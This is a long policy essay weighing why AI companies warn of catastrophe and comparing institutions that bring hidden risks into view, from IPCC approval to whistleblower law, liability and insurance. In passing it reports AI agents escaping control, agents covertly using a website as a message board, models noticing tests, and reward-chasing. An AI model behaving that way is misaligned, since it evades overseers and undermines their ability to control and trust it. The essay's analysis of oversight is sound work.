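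The AI industry had spent at least $55.7 million on the American midterm elections by the end of September, according to Wilkins, but the money went to groups with different aims. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major personal donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers a single national framework and has opposed candidates who back strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman could consistently support one national standard and oppose fifty state ones. Still, both companies had warned of disaster, and no one could have predicted from those warnings alone where the money would go. The spending may also have changed few results. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in 2025 that there was little evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's similar fund had swung elections.

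### What the warnings cost

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. Its decision to postpone its share sale is harder to interpret, because more than 15 American states were by then investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack, which was reason enough to delay.

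Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei called for stricter laws and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If its warnings had served only to attract investors, they should have faded after the sale.

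The six-week delay was real but perhaps did not set Anthropic back much. Smaller-scale research continued, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic already had an unreleased model from November that was well ahead of its best product. A delay sets back a company with a stronger model in reserve less than one that is trying to catch up.

OpenAI has been less open about specific failures than about the general dangers of AI. Independent researchers found that another group of its agents had probably been using a German website as a message board since May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and had not disclosed it. Admitting a specific failure is more likely to invite investigations and lawsuits than issuing a general warning about the future. But someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI should be especially keen to publish such cases,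 because they are the best evidence for the warning. OpenAI's silence therefore suggests that sincere fear does not fully explain its conduct, though Altman may hold that fear while the company's lawyers advise against disclosure.

Anthropic allowed the non-profit METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at about twice the earlier rate. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the company's safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Unlike the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors, Anthropic got an uncomfortable report, but it redacted some of the findings that METR considered most important for judging the risk.

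Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, pointed out in September that the companies were promising to choose evaluators themselves, not asking for more oversight from that centre. At about the same time, technology leaders signed a White House safety accord that was only "morally binding". Both facts are consistent with companies wanting to set the terms of their own oversight.

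By the end of November the two companies' positions had diverged. Amodei now wanted government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to block them. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI's proposal relied on agreement among the companies and gave governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Wanting to set the terms therefore explains OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's, although Anthropic was helping to draft the law it asked for.

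### The prospectus and the rehearsals

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among them and gave nearly a third of its length to the issue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Investors can sue if a prospectus omits an important risk, but a company rarely suffers for listing too many. Amodei had also described this danger in public for years, so leaving it out would have been hard to defend in court, and careful lawyers would have included it whatever the directors believed.

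The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but it shows how a disclosure rule can work on a risk that a company can't afford to cover. Anthropic told its investors that its product might destroy far more than the company could ever pay for, while Exxon apparently never gave its investors a comparable warning. Many investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway and, like the firm in Shavell's model, could lose only what they had put in.

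In October, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster, such as a cyberattack that cut off banking, electricity or water. Several industry insiders thought a major incident could come within 6 to 12 months. NDTV reported that the companies did not expect new regulation under current conditions but wanted to influence the laws politicians would consider after a catastrophe. One subject of the exercises was how to educate Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company rehearsed a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable.

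If Axios is right, AI executives, unlike Exxon's, privately expect roughly what they predict in public. That would be hard to explain if their warnings were only marketing. The evidence is much weaker than Exxon's memos, because nobody has published the plans, and insiders who describe their fears to a journalist are also addressing the public.

The rehearsals also fit the idea that companies want to write the rules. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said of Congress in September. After a disaster, legislators in a hurry may well take up whichever draft is ready. An executive who fears either liability or a panicked and useless law has good reason to prepare a better one.

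### A dispute over how to measure capability

The companies have also begun to argue over the unit in which any limit would be set. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he gave figures for its logarithm, which is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N].

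Here N is the number of small pieces in a text, roughly words or parts of words, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece before seeing it, p₂ to the second, and so on. Better predictions give a lower figure. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and its latest models below 0.8. The typical probability given to the correct next piece therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to more than 45% for the latest models. OpenAI tracks this figure because abilities such as sustained reasoning and hacking have appeared as it fell, though nobody could predict which ability would appear at which level.

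On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with perplexity as the main yardstick alongside other tests. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that the measure misses too much. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using a general capability score:

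| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on anything below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

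Each position suits its author to some extent. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. They also depend on the test text and how OpenAI cuts it into pieces, which thezvi called an obvious weakness in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower figure than its predecessors, so a cap might have stopped Anthropic early. Kaplan also reported that Anthropic's larger models did better on an automated test of misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest recent model to 2.67 for the largest. This result makes large training runs look safer, but he cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

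Kaplan's main argument is sound whatever his motives, because anyone can see the problem in the table. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses some improvements and is hard to compare between companies. Both men also gave rivals information that companies normally guard. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's law on advanced AI. A company that mainly wanted to stay below legal thresholds would have had good reason to keep that quiet, since legislators may now lower the number. Publishing such figures makes more sense for a company that wants to slow everyone down, or to have its own measure adopted, than for one that wants to keep rivals out.

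### Which explanations remain

Marketing alone can't account for Coxon, who left the industry, and it can't easily account for Anthropic's delay after its shares had sold. It probably still influences how the companies warn and which rules they favor, most clearly in the case of distillation. The hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from present harms failed its best test, which was on public opinion. A narrower version may be true of official lists of risks. Discrimination lost its place in the European code, and a bill with a threshold of 50 casualties would exclude most present harms, but nobody has shown that companies obtained either result by talking about extinction.

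Most of the evidence fits both sincere belief and a wish to set the terms. An executive who believes that AI could kill everyone would want to help write the rules, rehearse for a disaster and choose the standard of measurement, but so would one who merely expects regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who advised Coxon before he resigned, shares the companies' stated fear but thinks their talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act on it. Amodei's own statements also fit both explanations. In January he listed AI companies among the dangers and warned that the money at stake would tempt leaders to play down risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

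The danger does not depend on why AI companies warn about it. METR's investigators found the agents' escape in transcripts, which would be equally alarming if no AI company had planned to sell shares.

To separate the two motives, researchers would need cases where a rule makes AI safer but takes control away from the company. A law could let a public agency choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund as in Gujarat, and publish their findings without letting the company redact anything except genuine security secrets. Companies whose leaders mainly fear a catastrophe should accept such a law even if it slows them down, while those that mainly want to control how they are regulated should support evaluation in general but object to these three provisions.

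## Comparing institutions: which rules bring unwelcome futures into view

A law that took the choice of evaluators away from AI companies would be new, but governments have long tried to stop people with a stake in the outcome from deciding which dangers are taken seriously. Some rules govern who approves a scientific summary, scores a risk or joins a scenario exercise. Others affect who loses money or a job when a danger stays hidden. Hardly anyone has tested such rules by random assignment, as researchers did with Gujarat's auditors, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons and case histories.

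### Governments that approve every line

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, lets governments control some of its texts much more tightly than others. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, adopt the overall synthesis report section by section, and accept the underlying chapters written by scientists. Acceptance involves no line-by-line discussion, and the only substantive changes made to a chapter afterward are those that keep it consistent with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024). A finding that governments strike from the summary can therefore remain in a chapter, although few ministers will look for it there.

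Consensus among 195 governments is hard to reach. If each government independently had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, the chance that none would block it would be 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%, so about six sentences in seven would need rewriting or cutting. Real delegations trade concessions and many stay silent, but a single oil exporter still has far more influence over a sentence than it would under majority voting.

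Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained that governments had insisted on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", as Carbon Brief reported. In March 2023 delegates spent a week on another IPCC summary. Its authors had often copied text word for word from the panel's recent reports, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), but governments still had to agree on which findings mattered most. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* blames large emitters and oil producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, for weakening the summary. A leaked draft listed "vested interests" among the obstacles to ambitious change, but the final version did not. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report,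 Investigations Find* quotes a writer who thinks those interests got the phrase deleted, though the deletion alone doesn't show who was responsible.

Government review also improves the text. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, researchers who compared drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014 found that most became longer and clearer during review, apart from a few large political deletions. Several of the researchers had helped run one of the assessments, so they had some stake in a favourable answer.

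Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined all 4,954 comments that governments submitted on a draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. The summary's writers changed the text in response to about 31% of comments and deleted something in response to 8%. Any change of substance counted, however small. The United States asked why wind turbines supplied a larger share of electricity than the same capacity of solar panels, and the writers added an explanation. India asked them to delete the word "potential", and they did. Saudi Arabia objected that a sentence about warming under current policies was telling governments what to do, and the writers did not change it.

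The authors accepted comments from some governments more readily than from others. When British academics made up 12% of the team responsible for a passage, a British comment on it was about nine percentage points more likely to succeed. The comparison allows for differences between countries and between passages, so better-written British comments can't easily explain the result. Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked for ministries or companies, who should have been the easiest for a government to instruct. They suspect that career incentives explain the effect for academics, who depend on their own governments for research money and appointments. But when they asked 167 authors to judge invented comments labelled with different countries, the academics did not favour comments from their own country. That experiment was too small to rule out favouritism, and its participants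 worked alone, without a full report to cite in support of their decisions.

If Crippa and Bayer are right, a government can influence a summary by funding research at home, without pressuring anyone. This kind of influence would be hard to prohibit, and it gives an advantage to countries with many scientists. Five countries supplied almost 40% of the report's authors.

In return for this control, governments usually don't dispute an approved summary in later climate negotiations (Geden, 2025), so negotiators don't have to reopen the science each year. But a full round of reports takes up to seven years. That may be tolerable for the climate, but a seven-year-old report on AI would describe systems no longer in use.

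### When governments cannot agree

The UN Environment Programme had published a negotiated summary with each of its Global Environment Outlooks since 1997. In October 2025 governments met for five days but failed to approve one for the seventh edition. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed wording about phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes described in AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025). Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. The scientists would not change their findings, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, and the report came out that December without a summary.

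The objectors could not change the report itself, which runs to more than 1,200 pages, but they did block a government-endorsed summary, which is what most officials would have read. Whether a weaker summary would have been better is debatable. It would have committed oil exporters to something, but scientists known to give way under threat of a veto will face more such threats.

### Scientists who keep control of the text

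Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report under nearly the opposite rule. Governments nominated advisers who commented on a draft, and the writers decided what to do with the comments. The advisers came from 29 countries, including Britain, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. The EU, the OECD and the UN also nominated one each.

The United States had backed the 2025 edition. It commented on drafts of this one but declined to back the final version, perhaps because of the contents or because it was leaving international agreements in general. Under the IPCC's rules, its refusal could have blocked the summary, but here it had no effect on the text, which discusses loss of control at length.

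But the other governments committed to very little. Their advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent any government's views, so ministers can welcome it without acting on it.

An interested actor who cannot edit the findings may still affect which subjects the report covers. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to concentrate on emerging risks, after what they call extensive consultation. AI companies face lawsuits over copyright and bias, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the draft's reviewers. Nothing suggests that these companies asked for the narrower scope, and there was an ordinary reason for it, since a new UN panel was going to cover the broader subjects. Part of the secretariat was also based in the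 British government's AI Security Institute, so the report's independence depends partly on the institute choosing not to interfere.

The UN panel has rules meant to limit such influence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest before and after appointment. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

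The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American view that the panel was a "significant overreach". According to the Inquirer, the United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee helped to manage a state-owned bank. Disclosure had evidently not disqualified him. Britain supported the panel but asked it to publish how it would write its reports and settle disagreements. This request was reasonable because a secret procedure can hide influence even when every member is honest.

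The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* less than five months after its members took office. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, summarised one conclusion as "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She added that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

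A consensus rule protects a panel from false alarms but can also keep out a new danger. Suppose 80% of experts accept a finding, and a random panel of 40 includes it only if at least 36 members agree. The panel would include it about 8% of the time. Members who talk to each other will converge more than this calculation assumes, and the actual panel did agree on a warning about control. But agreeing that nobody can guarantee control is easier than agreeing on how likely we are to lose it, and planners need an estimate of that likelihood.

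Two other limits matter more. The resolution confines the panel to non-military uses of AI, so governments excluded their own armed forces from its agenda before it had any members. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies about loss of control is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Independence from government approval seems the better choice when a danger is new, because the danger first has to be described, and governments with approval power can delete descriptions they dislike. Approval is more useful once governments are negotiating over a shared problem and need a common set of facts. The failed environmental summary shows that requiring approval doesn't guarantee commitment either.

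### One worst case for each danger

A scientific report can describe a danger without any official having to prepare for it. In Britain, whether officials must prepare depends largely on a classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of it, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, assessing likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards.

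The method keeps planning affordable, but each step lets someone make a danger look smaller. The department responsible for a risk usually drafts its scenario and might also have to pay for the preparations. It can move an alarming version into the "highly unlikely" category without denying that it could happen. The top band for deaths on the published scale starts at just over 1,000, so an accident that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 800,000 get the same score for deaths. The overall impact score includes other kinds of harm, but a disaster too severe for a country to bear can still score about the same as one it could withstand.

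In July 2024, the first report of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The relevant scenarios in the 2017 risk register were pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and a new infectious disease, with up to about 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. It spread like pandemic influenza but, as in the new disease scenario, no vaccine or drug was ready, and nobody had planned for that combination.

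Hallett found five main flaws in how officials had assessed the risk. They relied too much on a single influenza scenario, and planned to cope with a disease rather than stop it spreading. They gave too little thought to how one emergency sets off others, and to long-term weaknesses such as poor health. Their assessments also had too little connection with their plans. The 2011 influenza strategy had treated trying to halt a new virus as a waste of resources, so there was little reason to build the large testing system that halting one would have required. Advisers shared assumptions and did not feel free enough to dissent, which Hallett called groupthink.

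It is hard to find an interested actor who gained from this. Suppliers of masks and tests would have profited from a wider plan. The government did save money, and preparations for leaving the EU took staff away from pandemic work, but both would also have happened if the government had simply been inattentive. South Korea had suffered an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015 and was much better prepared to test people. As on Japan's Sanriku coast, recent experience seems to have done more than any scoring system to make people take the risk seriously.

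Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios, having outsiders attack official plans (a practice called red teaming), and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. A range is harder for one department to skew, because it would have to soften several scenarios instead of one. But a range also demands more attention, since the register covers nearly ninety risks and three scenarios for each would give a local emergency planner well over two hundred to read. Publishing the full scoring would help outsiders find errors but, as with the Federal Reserve's stress-test models, it would also show departments which assumptions are worth adjusting.

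Artificial intelligence fits the register badly. The January 2025 edition has no scored scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. Officials treat AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency, and in July 2025 the government included it in a separate analysis of 26 such risks. The classified assessment may go further. There are legitimate reasons for this choice, since nobody can defend a five-year probability for loss of control, and a fire brigade could not act on one. But classing AI as a chronic risk mostly gives a named department something to monitor rather than a scenario to plan for. The escape of more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents in 2026 looked much more like a sudden emergency than a long-term pressure.

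### Who takes part, and what they can do about it

Producing more scenarios helps only if they change what people do. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the benefits practitioners claim. The only study that measured organisations' performance found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios made higher profits, but a profitable company can more easily afford a planning department. Other studies found that participants learned something. For example, managers at a Californian water agency changed their views on how to respond to climate change.

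Scenarios had less effect when they described a threat with no workable response. According to the review, managers tend to reject such scenarios, though the evidence for this comes mainly from a study of one management team. The finding is still plausible and fits Bénabou's account of denial. It suggests presenting the danger of loss of control together with a remedy, even a partial one such as a tested way to shut down a data centre. An interested company could also exploit this tendency by persuading officials that nothing can be done, in which case it may never have to argue that the danger is small.

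Formal models may also leave out surprises. The European Environment Agency describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies. Half of them included a sudden break with the past, and none of those relied on a formal model. An American commission looked at 20 sets of national security scenarios before the attacks of September 2001 and found that nearly all extended existing worries. An official who insists on modelled scenarios for rigour could unintentionally exclude the strangest dangers.

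Inviting more people, the usual remedy for a narrow exercise, may not stop the powerful from prevailing. Wodak (2014), in *Scientific Diversity, Scientific Uncertainty and Risk Mitigation Policy and Planning*, reviewed about 250 sources and warned that dominant participants can steer an exercise towards their own interests. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, add that powerful people may support a project in public and work against it in private. In a review they cite of 23 projects that involved local communities, only two showed any effect more than a year after they ended. The projects may have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of money, and reviewers can miss effects that nobody recorded.

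Cairns and Wright propose asking of every scenario who gains, who loses and "by which mechanisms of power". They admit there is no evidence that an earlier method built on this question has worked in practice, but trying it would take almost no effort. At the coastal plant, the finance ministry would have to explain in front of the fishing village why it preferred the scenario with a six-metre wave, although it could avoid much of the discomfort by sending a junior official.

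### Protecting people who speak up

Outsiders often learn of a danger only because an employee tells them, as happened at Hamaoka. Speaking out can be expensive for the employee. Until 2024, staff leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it.

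California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response to the report. In the European Union, a general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025.

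California's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on older laws, which mainly protect reports of law-breaking. A company could therefore weaken this protection by giving safety testing to outside contractors or by letting few people see all the relevant information. The law doesn't cover posts like Jacob Coxon's, which went to the public rather than to an official.

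In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law can entitle informants to a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. These findings suggest that a reward achieves more than a promise of protection alone, though health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. California's AI law offers no reward, and a report that prevents a catastrophe does not recover any money that could fund one.

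Rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and an attorney general's office has few people who can tell a real warning about a dangerous model from a disgruntled engineer's unfounded complaint. A regulator with its own technical staff could sort the reports faster. Even with a good reporting channel, insiders can report only what they know, not what a survey might have found if the owner had commissioned one.

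### Making the owner pay, or insure

Wider liability could give the owner a reason to commission that survey. In a 2021 study, Pat Akey and Ian Appel examined the effect of narrower liability, using a US Supreme Court decision that had made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries that gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution. Shavell's model predicts such an increase. The study also shows that the easiest way around a liability rule is to put the dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets.

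The European Union has extended strict product liability to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. A maker can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have known rather than on what the company chose to find out, so a company gains less by choosing not to investigate. But when a company holds nearly all the records of how its system behaves, what it avoids learning may be missing from scientific knowledge too. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a second proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their injury.

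Neither rule helps with damage beyond what a company could pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge for it in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the same fault. In simplified form, the extra damages would be

(chance of catastrophe × harm the firm could not pay) / chance of the smaller accident.

Shavell's firm has $50 billion and could cause a loss of $1,000 billion, which would leave $950 billion unpaid. If the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1% and the chance of a smaller accident is 10%, the proposal would charge the firm an extra $9.5 billion after the smaller accident. The firm could pay that, so it would take the unpaid $950 billion into account from the start. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, with the firm's own experts testifying, and the proposal does nothing if the first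 accident is the catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would give a second company, the insurer, a financial stake in the risk. When Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks, owners had to buy private insurance, and insurers charged more for old or badly kept tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in a 2011 study that leaks fell by more than 20%. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn what makes them leak. No insurer has that experience with a runaway AI system, and the world's reinsurers together had only about $700 billion of capital to cover losses in 2024.

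Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI for several kinds of liability policy, and the company that writes standard American policy wording issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. According to the Financial Times, AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to do so. A few specialist insurers instead began to sell cover for AI errors.

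This is partly because AI losses could all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them should expect about $100 million in claims and will almost never need more than $150 million. If all 10,000 businesses rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, the expected total is the same, but there is a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims.

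An insurance exclusion is a useful signal because insurers give up premiums when they refuse to cover a risk. But it may reflect missing data more than great danger, and it removes the insurer's incentive to find out how dangerous the risk is. A legislature could restore that incentive, at least for medium-sized accidents, by requiring cover up to a fixed sum. The public would still bear the largest losses if the sum were too low, as it is for American nuclear plants. Too high a sum would stop small developers from operating while their largest rivals could still pay, as we would expect from Yandle's theory.

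### Parliaments that look ahead

Courts and insurers react to losses that somebody can price, but Finland's parliament has a standing body, the Committee for the Future, to consider dangers before that is possible. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term the government must present a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee's 17 members draft parliament's reply. They also choose subjects of their own, such as the effects of new technology.

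The committee makes it harder for a government to leave the future off the agenda entirely. There is little evidence that it changes decisions, largely because it seldom handles bills and so there are few decisions to examine. An emergency supply agency with habits dating from the Cold War, rather than the committee, deserves the credit for Finland's unusually large stocks of protective equipment at the start of the pandemic. Because the committee cannot delay anything, interested actors have little need to get around it. It also uses few resources, mainly the time of 17 politicians who might otherwise have worked on this year's budget.

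Bodies with more power have not always lasted. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it demand information from the government and ask for time to comment on bills. Members of parliament came to resent its interference and expense, and did not renew it after its first term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and had merged the post into a general ombudsman's office by 2012.

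Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. The commissioner opposed a planned motorway expected to cost well over £1 billion, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so her objection may not have been decisive. She could advise and embarrass ministers but not overrule them, which may help explain why the office still exists.
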